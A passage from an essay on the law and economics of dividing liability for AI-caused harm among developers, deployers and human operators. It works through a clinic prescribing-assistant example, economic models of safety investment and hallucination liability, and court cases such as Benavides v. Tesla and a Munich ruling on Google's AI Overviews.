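Under negligence, patients may never be able to prove that the developer skipped its tests. The mixed rule in the last row deals with this problem by making the developer pay for every accident unless the clinic chain or the nurse was careless, in which case the careless party pays. Testing costs the developer $20,000 and leaves it with $20,000 in expected damages, while skipping the tests leaves it with $60,000 in expected damages. The developer therefore tests, and no court has to look at its test records. The court only has to judge monitoring and review, which happen at the clinic and are easier to reconstruct.

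The mixed rule also adds the remaining $20,000 to the developer's price, so clinics use the assistant only when it is worth its full cost. For harm to strangers and patients, the mixed rule seems better than applying negligence to every party, as long as the developer's precautions are the hardest for courts to observe.

### Joint and several liability

When two or more parties are at fault, the law must also determine how much the victim can collect from each. Under proportionate liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any one of them, and that party can then recover the others' shares through contribution.

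*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares proportionate liability with joint and several liability using a $100,000 injury. The victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under proportionate liability, the rich defendant owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant, who can then seek $98,000 from the poorer one but will recover nothing if that defendant has no money.

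Joint and several liability seems harsh, and some American states have compromised by applying it only to defendants who bear at least half, or more than half, of the fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has no such threshold and makes firms jointly and severally liable whenever more than one of them is liable for the same damage.

The choice between proportionate liability and joint and several liability affects how careful the parties are when one of them cannot pay. Suppose the clinic chain is nearly bankrupt, so it ignores the threat of lawsuits and skips monitoring, while the nurse is careful. Suppose also that juries usually assign 80% of the fault to the clinic chain. Under proportionate liability, a developer that skips testing faces 20% of $90,000, or $18,000, and saves money by not testing. Under joint and several liability, it faces the full $90,000 and tests. If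 joint and several liability applied only to parties with more than 50% of the fault, the developer would again face $18,000.

Joint and several liability therefore gives a rich developer a reason to care about which customers it supplies. The developer may refuse to sell to some small firms with useful products, or demand proof of insurance from them. This drawback would probably be acceptable for a prescribing assistant, but probably not for a scheduling tool.

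### When prices undo the legal division

In some cases it makes no difference which firm the law holds liable, because the firms adjust the price. Suppose the developer has costs of $50,000 a year besides testing and damages, and competition keeps its fee equal to its costs. If the clinic chain has to pay for all harm, the developer charges $70,000 for a tested model. The chain spends another $20,000 on monitoring and review and expects to pay $20,000 in damages, so the assistant costs it $110,000 a year. If the developer has to pay instead, it charges $90,000 and requires monitoring and review in the contract. The chain spends $20,000 on those, so it still pays $110,000 in total. The firms take all three precautions in both cases.

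This works only if the clinic chain can tell a tested model from an untested one, the developer can check that the monitoring takes place, and both firms have enough money to pay the damages.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, measured as data for safety training. Each firm then negotiates an access fee with the provider. After that, the firms decide how much safety training to add with their own data, and finally how much to sell. Accidents cost the firms money through lost reputation or penalties, but in the basic version they cost the provider nothing.

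The developer still invests in safety, because a safer model saves its customers money and so it can charge them more. But it may invest too little, because it spends the money before negotiating the fee and then gets only part of the saving. In the clinic example, testing saves a liable clinic chain $40,000 a year. If the developer can bargain for 40% of that, it collects $16,000 for tests that cost $20,000, so it will not run them.

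The problem shrinks when one round of testing serves many customers. With ten such chains, the developer would collect $160,000. In Tsoy's model, a provider with enough customers may invest so much in safety that the customers invest nothing. When the provider underinvests, its customers would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but each negotiates alone and pays only for its own benefit.

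But competition generally leads the provider's customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a firm that lowers its accident costs can also take business from its rivals. As long as these firms do some safety training themselves, they cut back by as much as the provider adds, so the total stays the same. A legal minimum for the provider alone therefore raises safety in this model only if it exceeds the level the firms would have reached anyway. A lower minimum only shifts expense from the firms to the provider.

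In an extension, Tsoy makes the provider liable for accidents too, and lets each firm negotiate its safety spending together with its access fee. Shifting part of the firms' existing liability to the provider then changes neither safety spending nor anyone's profits, because the provider passes its liability on through a higher fee.

Adding new liability can make firms spend more or less on safety. In Tsoy's model, spending on safety rises with M × b, where M is the gap between the most that buyers would pay for a product and the costs that safety work cannot remove, and b is the accident costs that safety work can reduce. If M is 50 and b is 2, M × b is 100. A new liability that adds 1 to the reducible costs and 1 to the unavoidable ones raises this to 49 × 3 = 147, so firms spend more on safety. A liability that adds 1 to the reducible costs and 20 to the unavoidable ones lowers it to 30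 × 3 = 90, so firms spend less, because the business has become too small to justify as much safety work.

If the developer or the deployer already bears a loss, a law that shifts it from one to the other may mainly change the price the deployer pays for access to the model. A law affects safety more when it makes someone pay for losses that victims now bear, especially losses that better testing or monitoring would prevent.

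Tsoy's result covers frequent, modest errors, not catastrophes, and it assumes that the provider's customers are alike and that the provider can raise its fee. A developer that publishes its model's weights for free download has no contract with the firms that use them, so it cannot pass liability on or earn anything from a safer model. Tsoy calculates that firms relying on such a model would generally end up with less safety training in total, because no developer invests in safety on behalf of all of them.

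### When a duty on deployers alone backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reached a more worrying conclusion about rules that apply only to deployers. In their model, a regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, for one or more deployers, or for both. The developer and deployer then agree on how to split the revenue. The developer builds the technology to some level of safety, which the deployer can then raise. In the simplest version, revenue grows in proportion to the final level of safety, and each firm's costs grow with the square of the improvement it makes.

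If all the cost and revenue figures are 1 and the revenue is split evenly, then with no rule the developer brings safety to 0.25, the deployer raises it to 0.50, and each earns about 0.19. If the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.40, the developer knows the deployer must reach that level anyway, so it spends nothing on safety and earns 0.20. The deployer does all the safety work, earns 0.04 and stops at the legal minimum, so the product is less safe than it would be without the rule.

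Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak standard for deployers will backfire in this way. A standard cannot do so if it is at or above the level the firms would have reached without regulation.

Standards for both firms can work much better. If the regulator requires 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the deployer, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did with no rule. The firms could not have arranged this on their own, because once the developer has done its part, the deployer earns more by doing less than it promised. This is the free-riding that Holmström described. A negligence standard for each firm would have a similar effect, since each could rely on the other to do its share.

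Tsoy also tested standards for deployers and found no backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simplified costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining over fees. The timing of the deal probably explains much of the difference. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so a developer that leaves the safety work to its customer keeps the same percentage. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves more work to its customers makes its AI model less valuable to them, and they pay less for it.

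Which model fits depends on the contract. If a developer can reset its prices often and its customers can switch to a competitor, Tsoy's result is the better guide. A long-term partnership with a fixed revenue share is closer to the model of Laufer and colleagues, and regulating only the deployer in such a partnership could backfire. Adding a duty on the developer helps only if the duties are strict enough. In the example above, minimums of 0.10 for the developer and 0.40 for the deployer would still backfire, because the developer would do only the required 0.10 and the product would reach 0.40 instead of 0.50. The rules avoid this problem if the deployer's minimum is at least the 0.50 that the firms would have reached without a rule, as long as the duties are not so strict that the firms abandon the product.

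### Customers who cannot pay

The price mechanism works less well when a deployer has little money, because the deployer does not fear liability enough to pay for a safer model. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied products whose users injure other people. They concluded that making the manufacturer liable is undesirable if users can pay for all the harm they do. Users who expect to pay for harm will handle the product carefully and pay extra for safety features, so the manufacturer has a reason to supply them.

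In one economic model, if users are alike and have limited assets, the best rule is residual liability for the manufacturer. The user pays as much as it can, and the manufacturer pays the rest.

Suppose the clinic chain is strictly liable but has only $200,000. Monitoring costs $15,000 and lowers the chance of losing that sum by 3 percentage points, an expected saving of $6,000, so the chain does not monitor. Under residual liability, the developer pays the other $800,000. Testing costs it $20,000 and saves it an expected $32,000, so it tests. The developer also saves an expected $24,000 if the chain monitors, so it can offer a $10,000 discount to chains that do, which leaves both firms better off.

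Hay and Spier found that this rule leads to the wrong volume of sales when the customers who value the product most are also unusually likely or unlikely to cause harm. For example, a large clinic chain that hurriedly renews thousands of prescriptions might value the model most and also be the most likely to cause harm. If the developer charges every clinic the same, the careful ones pay part of the cost of the chain's accidents. An AI developer that can see how its customers use the model could reduce this distortion by charging risky ones more.

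### What counts as a defect

The definition of a defect determines how close product liability comes to strict liability and how responsibility is divided between developer and deployer. It makes economic sense for the definition to depend on the cause of the problem, because different firms control different causes.

Three versions of the clinic's accident show how this works. In the first, the model fails to notice that two common drugs are dangerous together. Only the developer could have found this flaw cheaply for every customer at once, so a court should call it a defect. In the second, the clinic chain connects the assistant to patient records that are six months out of date. The developer's product works as it should, so the chain should bear the loss. In the third, the chain uses the assistant for children although the developer's instructions limit it to adults. This is misuse,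 and the chain should normally be liable. But if the developer could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it at little cost, for instance by having the assistant refuse any patient under 18, making the developer liable would prevent more accidents.

Autonomy makes these lines harder to draw. The more the assistant does by itself, the less the clinic chain can do to prevent a mistake, which is a reason to count more mistakes as defects. The developer also influences how careful its customers are through its warnings, interface and advertising. If it sells the assistant as needing no supervision, it has a weak case for blaming a chain that did not supervise it.

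Courts also need to know whose component failed. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register that records which firm holds each layer of an AI system, from the computers it runs on to the records of its conduct, so that liability for a failed layer can go to the firm that controls it. The register would help the patient work out whom to sue, but it would help less with accidents caused by two layers working badly together, such as when a model misreads the format of a database even though each works properly on its own.

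### Contracts between the firms

Developers and deployers can reallocate liability between themselves through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, and disclaimers, in which a seller refuses responsibility for certain losses. In 2023, Microsoft promised its business customers that it would defend them against copyright infringement suits over the output of its Copilot assistants and pay any judgment or settlement, provided they had used the built-in safeguards.

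Microsoft was well placed to judge that risk because it knew more than its customers about how the assistants worked. The condition about safeguards gave customers a reason to keep the safeguards on, much as a negligence rule would.

But the pledge does not take away a copyright owner's right to sue the customer, because a contract binds only its parties. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), contracts can allocate loss between the deployer and the provider of a model but cannot allocate it to the person harmed. If the developer's terms make the clinic chain responsible for all injuries, the patient can still sue the developer, who then has to recover the money from the chain. If the chain has gone bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. The EU's product liability directive goes further and bars firms from using contract terms to limit what they owe an injured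 person, even if that person is their own customer.

Indemnities can also weaken the incentives that liability law is meant to create. Suppose the clinic chain agrees to reimburse the developer for every claim and cannot check whether the developer tests. The developer then has no financial reason to test. If testing stops and only monitoring and review remain, the total cost to society rises from $60,000 to $80,000 a year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party the rules leave unexposed is likely to invest too little in reducing it. An indemnity can leave a party unexposed in this way even when the law makes it liable.

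This matters most when one side has much more bargaining power. A large hospital group can insist on seeing test results before it accepts an indemnity clause, while a small clinic usually has to accept the standard terms or go without the system.

### Colorado's rule

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also concludes that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability among the parties behind an AI system, but Colorado has done so in one area. An act of its General Assembly, approved in May 2026 and in force from January 1, 2027, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as credit, education and employment. If someone sues over unlawful discrimination in such a decision, the court must allocate fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

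The act does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. A rejected job applicant may therefore recover only part of the loss if the employer has no money, unless another Colorado law makes the developer liable for the rest.

The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This rule protects a developer whose customer uses a translation tool to rank job applicants. It also gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly. A firm that knows employers use its general-purpose model to screen applicants could leave hiring out of its documents and advertisements, then argue that it is not liable. Developers would find it harder to avoid liability this way under the usual product liability approach to misuse, which depends on what the maker could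 have foreseen and cheaply prevented.

The act also voids any contract between a developer and a deployer to the extent that it indemnifies either firm for discrimination that results from its own conduct. A developer can still rely on an indemnity for uses it did not intend or market, if it has met the act's disclosure duties, and both firms may buy insurance. The ban keeps part of the loss with the firm that caused it, even when that firm has the stronger bargaining position. Tsoy's result suggests that the developer will recover much of its expected cost through higher prices, but the ban can still improve safety where deployers cannot check what they are buying, because a developer that has to pay for discrimination by its system saves money by fixing the system.

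The rule is narrow and would not help the patient who received a dangerous drug, because that patient's claim does not involve discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the act gives individuals no new right to sue. They must rely on existing discrimination law, while the attorney general enforces the act's duties on disclosure and human review.

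### The first court rulings

American courts have begun to decide when a developer can be liable for how customers use its product. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant sued the maker of software that employers use to screen candidates. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, accepting that Workday could count as the employers' agent if they had handed it the job of rejecting applicants. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) overstates this ruling by presenting the company as liable under the law of agency, which governs people and firms that act on another's behalf. The ruling still matters because it lets a plaintiff sue a software maker directly for decisions its customers made with its product.

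*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge treated the chatbot as a product and declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was protected speech. The judge also let the mother's claim against Google continue on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. Of the early cases, this one comes closest to holding a developer liable for a deployer's service. Like *Mobley*, the ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, not what share a supplier should pay.

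Hilbert would divide liability by tracing the human choices behind a system, from the goal its designers set to the instructions its user typed. Each party would bear more responsibility the more specific its intentions were and the more foreseeable the harm. This would help a court explain why a developer is responsible for a model's general tendencies and a deployer for the setting in which it put the model. But as a way of preventing accidents, it has the flaw that Holmström identified. If the developer's intentions make it liable for 30% of the clinic's loss, running tests that cost $20,000 saves it only $12,000. Hilbert also argues that everyone involved owes a duty of care. This duty would do more for the patient, provided that a firm which alone breaches it pays the whole loss.

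## How much the human operator should bear

The nurse in the clinic example can stop a dangerous renewal by reading the patient's record before approving it. That takes time, and a court can rarely tell a careful review from a quick click. A nurse who isn't liable for mistakes may start approving renewals without a real review, but making the nurse fully liable gives the developer less reason to improve the model.

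*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) presents an economic model of liability for hallucinations, the confident but false outputs that AI systems sometimes produce. It examines whether the developer or the professional who relied on the output should pay for the harm.

### An expert who can check the AI

In the model, an expert chooses between a safe act and a risky one, such as a surgeon who can prescribe an established drug or operate. Operating is worth V to the surgeon, but with probability q it causes harm H to the patient, and the surgeon suffers a loss d from damaged reputation or distress.

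Before choosing, the surgeon can buy advice from an AI system. With probability p, the system's accuracy, the advice rests on sound information and is right. Otherwise the advice is a hallucination and is right by chance half the time. The surgeon can pay k to check the advice. A check exposes a hallucination with probability m and never flags sound advice.

The developer acts first and can spend money to improve the technology's accuracy beyond a baseline that everyone knows. The surgeon cannot see whether the developer has done so.

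De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. If each unit is $1,000, operating is worth $4,000 and a bad outcome costs $24,000. Without AI, operating is a mistake, because a 30% chance of losing $24,000 is an expected loss of $7,200, more than the $4,000 it is worth.

Now suppose the AI is 50% accurate and advises on 1,000 patients. It recommends surgery for 600 of them, and surgery would harm 75 of those. If the surgeon follows the advice without checking it, the total gain is $600,000, or $600 per patient. Checking all 600 recommendations costs $120,000 and reveals that 200 of them are hallucinations. The surgeon then operates on 400 patients, harms 15, and the gain rises to $1,120 per patient.

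A surgeon who is liable for the harm faces these same sums, and so checks the advice. If the developer is liable instead, the surgeon loses only reputation when an operation goes wrong. Following the advice unchecked is then worth $2,100 per patient to the surgeon, compared with $1,420 for checking it, so the surgeon stops checking.

The developer, by contrast, does not improve accuracy when the surgeon is liable, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for accuracy that the surgeon cannot see. If the developer is liable instead, each extra percentage point of accuracy saves it $30 per patient in damages. With the cost figures in the paper's illustration, it spends $200 per patient to raise accuracy from 50% to 63%.

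| Who pays for the harm | What the surgeon does | Accuracy | Gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Follows the AI unchecked | 50% | $600 |
| Surgeon | Checks | 50% | $1,120 |
| Developer | Follows the AI unchecked | 63% | $987 |

Making nobody liable has the faults of both other rules. Making the surgeon liable is best here because the check takes little effort and catches most hallucinations, which is worth more than 13 points of accuracy.

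### When developer liability makes people too cautious

Developer liability usually makes the expert less careful, but De Chiara and colleagues point out exceptions. An expert with a lot of reputation to lose may check too often. If the AI is poor, a liable expert would choose the safe act, but one who is not liable might use the AI anyway and check it to protect their reputation. That checking is wasteful because the risky act was not worth considering.

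They also describe an expert who is not liable and becomes too timid. This expert fears for their reputation and knows they will not bother to check the AI, so they avoid it and choose the safe act, although a liable expert would have used the AI and checked it. This result looks wrong because, for a given level of accuracy, removing someone's liability can only make using the AI and checking it more attractive. The proof's conditions can all hold only if a check catches more than 100% of hallucinations.

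The developer can still be too cautious. If the baseline accuracy is 20%, a liable developer expects the surgeon to follow bad advice without checking it. The damages would exceed any price the developer could charge, so it does not sell the system. A liable surgeon would use the same system, check its advice, and gain $196 per patient.

### Why the best rule can change over time

The same formulas give different answers as the technology improves.

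| Baseline accuracy | Gain per patient if the surgeon is liable | Gain per patient if the developer is liable |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $196, with checks | $0, system not sold |
| 50% | $1,120, with checks | $987, no checks |
| 70% | $1,736, with checks | $1,781, no checks |
| 90% | $2,360, no checks | $2,601, no checks |

In this example, developer liability becomes the better rule at a baseline of about 65%. Checking does less good as hallucinations become rarer. At 90% even a liable surgeon stops checking, so surgeon liability no longer has a benefit to offset the extra investment that developer liability encourages. De Chiara and colleagues prove that developer liability is always better once the baseline is high enough.

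The crossover point depends on the task, and cheaper or better checks move it up. A legislature should therefore not expect to switch rules for all AI systems on the same date. A rule for radiology could reasonably shift liability to developers years before a rule for legal research does.

This trade-off does not arise in many decisions. Some acts are worth doing even without AI advice, so favourable advice only confirms what the expert would have done. In the model, nobody checks such advice under either rule, so developer liability is always better in these cases. Most prescription renewals are probably of this kind. But a check in the model shows only whether the AI's advice has a sound basis. A nurse who reads the record may also learn that the patient has developed kidney disease, which makes the review more valuable than the model implies.

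The case for developer liability also depends on buyers being unable to see how accurate each system is. If they could, operator liability would lead operators to check the right amount and developers to invest the right amount in accuracy, because buyers would pay more for accurate systems. Credible independent tests could therefore partly replace a liability rule. The model also assumes that both parties can pay damages in full, which is doubtful for most individual operators.

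Better human checking also weakens the developer's incentive to prevent errors. If the surgeon catches 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer saves only a fifth as much by preventing them as it would if the surgeon caught none.

### Letting operators escape liability by checking

Lawmakers can try to get both benefits through what De Chiara and colleagues call conditional liability, where the expert is liable unless they checked the AI's advice, in which case the developer pays. At a baseline of 50%, if the surgeon can prove both that the check took place and what it found, the surgeon checks and the developer raises accuracy to 53%. The gain is $1,194 per patient, more than under either simple rule.

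Shifting liability to the developer when the surgeon checks the AI's output works badly if the surgeon can prove only that the check took place. The surgeon then pays $200 for a check, ignores any hallucination it exposes, operates anyway and leaves the developer liable. The gain falls to $861, less than under plain developer liability. A hospital that logs each check but not its result would create this incentive. Surgeons with more to lose from a bad outcome would act on the result without being required to.

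Conditional liability also fails when the AI becomes very accurate. Once errors are rare enough, the surgeon would rather risk liability than check the system. The developer then escapes liability and stops investing. The remedy is to require checks only while they are worthwhile. If a court accepts that a reasonable surgeon would not check a system that is 98% accurate, the surgeon is not at fault and the developer remains liable.

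### Operators who trust the system too much

The surgeon in this model judges risk correctly, but real operators often rely too heavily on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) studies an operator who buys an algorithm and can see its quality but overestimates how often it is right.

If the operator does not underestimate the algorithm's errors, making the operator fully liable works well, because the developer can charge more for a better algorithm. An operator who underestimates the errors will not pay the full value of reducing them, so the developer invests too little.

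To see how this happens in the clinic example, suppose the nurse owns a small practice, buys the assistant directly, and believes its errors are only 40% as common as they are. A fully liable nurse then values the developer's testing at $16,000 a year instead of $40,000, so the developer cannot recover the $20,000 cost and does not test. The nurse also skips review, which costs $5,000, because they think it prevents only $4,000 of harm. If the developer is fully liable instead, it tests, but the nurse has no financial reason to review anything.

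Sharing the loss can help when review is cheap. If review costs $2,000, the nurse will do it as long as the nurse bears at least half the loss. With an equal split, testing saves the developer $20,000 in damages and lets it charge $8,000 more, which together exceed the $20,000 cost, so the developer tests and the nurse reviews. Obidzinski and Oytana likewise conclude, in general terms, that the operator should bear just enough of the loss to keep using their own judgment, and the developer should bear the rest. If no share can achieve that, or if the operator's judgment is not worth its cost, the developer should bear the whole loss.

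This split works better than the three-way split of the clinic's losses because the developer sells to the operator and recovers part of the operator's saving through the price. But it depends on knowing how biased operators are. If a court gave the nurse 40% instead of 50%, the nurse would not do the review at all.

Obidzinski and Oytana prefer a negligence rule for the developer where courts can apply it. The operator pays for any harm if the developer has met a set standard of quality, and otherwise the developer pays for all of it. This gives the developer a reason to meet the standard, and the operator still has a reason to be careful. If the standard is too low, biased operators will not notice the poor quality. If it is too high, the developer may ignore it and pay for the harm, and operators who expect that will stop using their judgment.

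Inattention causes a related problem. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, assume that people pay less attention as a system handles more situations. In their example, a car without automation always needs the driver, one with low autonomy needs the driver 60% of the time, and one with high autonomy 20% of the time. When the driver has to act, the expected harm is 10 without automation, 20 with low autonomy and 30 with high autonomy.

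Including the driver's effort and the cost of development, the total cost to society is 39 for the high-autonomy car, 41 for the low-autonomy car and 50 for no automation. A manufacturer that pays for no harm earns more from the low-autonomy car. Strict liability leads it to build the safer, high-autonomy car, but also to raise the price until the quarter of drivers who underrate their own inattention refuse to buy. Because those drivers go on driving without automation, the total cost in this example is 48, which is worse than with the low-autonomy car, at least until competition brings down the price.

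### Making the developer pay when everyone was careful

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule called manufacturer residual liability. An operator whose negligence causes the harm pays for it. If only the victim was negligent, the victim bears the loss. If both took due care, the manufacturer pays, even if its product had no defect. The manufacturer corresponds to the developer in the clinic example, where a similar mix of strict liability for the developer and negligence for the others led all three parties to take precautions.

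Under this rule the manufacturer pays because the operator was careful, whereas Hay and Spier's residual liability depends on the operator being too poor to pay.

In the model, the rule leads operators and victims to take the right amount of care and manufacturers to spend the right amount on safety research, without courts ever having to judge that research. Competition then favours safe machines even if buyers know nothing about safety, because the maker of a dangerous machine has to add its expected damages to the price.

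The weakness is that operators use the system too much, as careful drivers drive too much under negligence. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge by use. If the clinic's assistant handles 10,000 renewals a year and $20,000 of harm remains after every precaution, a fee of $2 per renewal covers that harm, and a clinic that doubles its renewals pays twice as much. Cloud services already meter their customers' use, so charging this way is easier for AI models than for most machines.

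The rule depends heavily on operators taking care. Suppose the nurse skips the review half the time. The developer then pays for only half the harm that testing would prevent, or $20,000 a year, which is what the tests cost. If the nurse skips it more often, the developer stops testing. A developer could even gain from a design that encourages carelessness, since each lapse shifts the loss to the operator. Courts could prevent this by keeping the developer liable for lapses that its design or advertising encouraged.

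### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have applied something close to pure operator liability to lawyers who cite cases that do not exist. The New York lawyer Steven Schwartz, for example, cited six cases that ChatGPT had made up (De Chiara, Manna and Singh 2025, earlier version). In 2023 a federal judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI, but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

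Liability theory supports holding lawyers responsible for AI-invented citations in their filings. Looking up a citation takes minutes and almost always reveals whether the case exists. One careful lawyer can protect the client, the opponent and the court. Lawyers also have a professional reputation at stake, and their clients often cannot tell a real citation from an invented one.

It is harder to establish whether the sanctions deter anyone. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, which listed several hundred by the end of 2025. The number has grown quickly, but so has lawyers' use of AI, and judges and opponents now look for invented citations. If AI-drafted filings triple while sanctions double, the rate of sanctions per filing falls by a third. A useful measure would be the number of invented citations per AI-assisted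 filing, but no court records how many filings are AI-assisted. Many of the people in the database also had no lawyer, so professional discipline could not have deterred them.

Sanctions on lawyers for invented citations cost AI developers nothing, so in the model of De Chiara and colleagues, developers would have no reason to reduce these errors. That prediction is probably too pessimistic, because lawyers can easily find invented citations and switch to a better product. It is more worrying for misleading summaries of real cases, which are harder to notice.

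### Readers of AI search summaries

Operator liability makes much less sense when the operator is a member of the public using a search engine. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled on 28 May on an AI Overview, the summary that Google places with its search results. The overview had linked two affiliated German publishers to scams and subscription traps. The publishers said it had confused them with unrelated companies.

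The court treated the summary as Google's own content and held Google directly liable, without the protection that European law gives to hosts and search engines. It prohibited Google from repeating the false statements and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the overviews use their own words, that they contain claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them as ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy.

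The overview linked to web pages where readers could have checked it, but this did not protect Google. The decision makes economic sense because a reader who believes a false summary loses little, while the publisher loses a customer. No court would make the reader pay for that loss, so the reader has almost no reason to check the summary on the publisher's behalf. If 1,000 readers each needed two minutes to check it, they would take 33 hours in total to catch an error that Google could correct once for everyone.

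The publishers complained on 2 February 2026, and a similar summary still appeared on 10 February. Google's later summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company of a similar kind. So Google could fix the summaries, but a correction made after a complaint doesn't help readers who have already seen the error.

The ruling is only an interim injunction, which orders Google to stop but awards no damages (Vetrugno 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). It may lead Google to show fewer summaries about companies, including accurate warnings about real scams. Ramakrishnan fears that strict liability would have the same effect on medical information.

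### A driver, a car and a divided verdict

*Benavides v. Tesla* falls between these cases, because both the operator and the manufacturer could have prevented the accident. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He bent down to pick up a phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

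In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of that $129 million is about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

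Under manufacturer residual liability, Tesla would probably have owed nothing, because McGee was plainly careless. McGee would have owed the full $129 million, though few drivers have that much. Conditional liability would have had the same result, because McGee was not supervising the car.

The jury's split fits the research on biased and inattentive operators better. Tesla maintained that Autopilot was never a substitute for the driver's attention, but Hanson Bridgett notes that the company made bold claims about it. A manufacturer that encourages drivers to overrate its system should not escape liability when they do. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) calls the verdict a warning that juries may not accept a strategy of blaming the driver.

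If Tesla paid only its 33% share of the losses, it would ignore any precaution that cost more than a third of the harm it prevented. With punitive damages, it owes about $243 million, or 188% of the victims' losses. If it expected similar verdicts, it would have reason to spend too much on preventing such crashes or to withdraw useful features.

In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026) reported that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to reverse the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. If the court applied that limit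 to Tesla's share of the compensation, Tesla would owe about $170 million. That is still 132% of the losses, so Tesla would have a strong reason to make inattentive driving harder even though the jury blamed the driver for two-thirds of the crash.

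## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Most of the calculations so far assume that a firm ordered to pay $1,000,000 can do so. A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. For example, a developer with $600,000 in assets is partly judgment-proof if its model can do $1,000,000 of harm.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed the incentives of injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A court cannot take more than an injurer has, so someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such an injurer takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility cannot lose more than $100 million.

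### Why negligence works better on poorer firms

Suppose the clinic chain and the nurse are careful, so the chance of harm is 6% if the developer skips testing and 2% if it tests. Testing costs $20,000. The developer's assets, y, are worth less than $1,000,000, and it loses all of them after any accident for which it is liable.

Under strict liability, the developer compares 20,000 + 0.02y with 0.06y, and tests only if

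0.04y > 20,000, so y > $500,000

Under negligence, a developer that tests owes nothing. It compares 20,000 with 0.06y, and tests only if

0.06y > 20,000, so y > $333,333

Under strict liability, testing reduces the developer's liability only by the four points of risk that the tests remove, whereas under negligence it removes liability for all six.

| Developer's assets | Saving from testing under strict liability | Saving from testing under negligence |
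|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $8,000, so no tests | $12,000, so no tests |
| $400,000 | $16,000, so no tests | $24,000, so it tests |
| $600,000 | $24,000, so it tests | $36,000, so it tests |

For a firm with assets of $400,000, the total cost to society is $60,000 a year under negligence and $80,000 under strict liability. More generally, Shavell proved that when injurers can choose any level of care, their care rises gradually with their wealth under strict liability, whereas under negligence it jumps to the efficient level before their wealth matches the harm they might do.

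Negligence loses this advantage if patients often fail to prove that the developer skipped its tests. If they prove it half the time, the developer expects to pay only 0.03y for skipping the tests, and the threshold rises to about $667,000. The two rules have the same threshold when patients prove it two-thirds of the time.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) qualifies Shavell's result in another way. Shavell assumes that care takes effort, not money. If care takes money, a firm that an accident would bankrupt loses less by spending it, because the victim would otherwise take that money after an accident. Strict liability can then lead to more care than negligence. In the clinic example the effect is tiny, lowering the strict liability threshold from $500,000 to $490,000, because a tested model rarely causes an accident. The effect would be larger for a product that often causes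 accidents.

### Becoming judgment-proof on purpose

A firm can also deliberately hold few assets that victims could claim. The simplest way is to sell the risky product through a subsidiary, a separate company that the parent firm owns. A parent normally loses only what it has invested in the subsidiary. If a company with billions of dollars sells the prescribing assistant through a subsidiary with $200,000, the subsidiary has no financial reason to test it.

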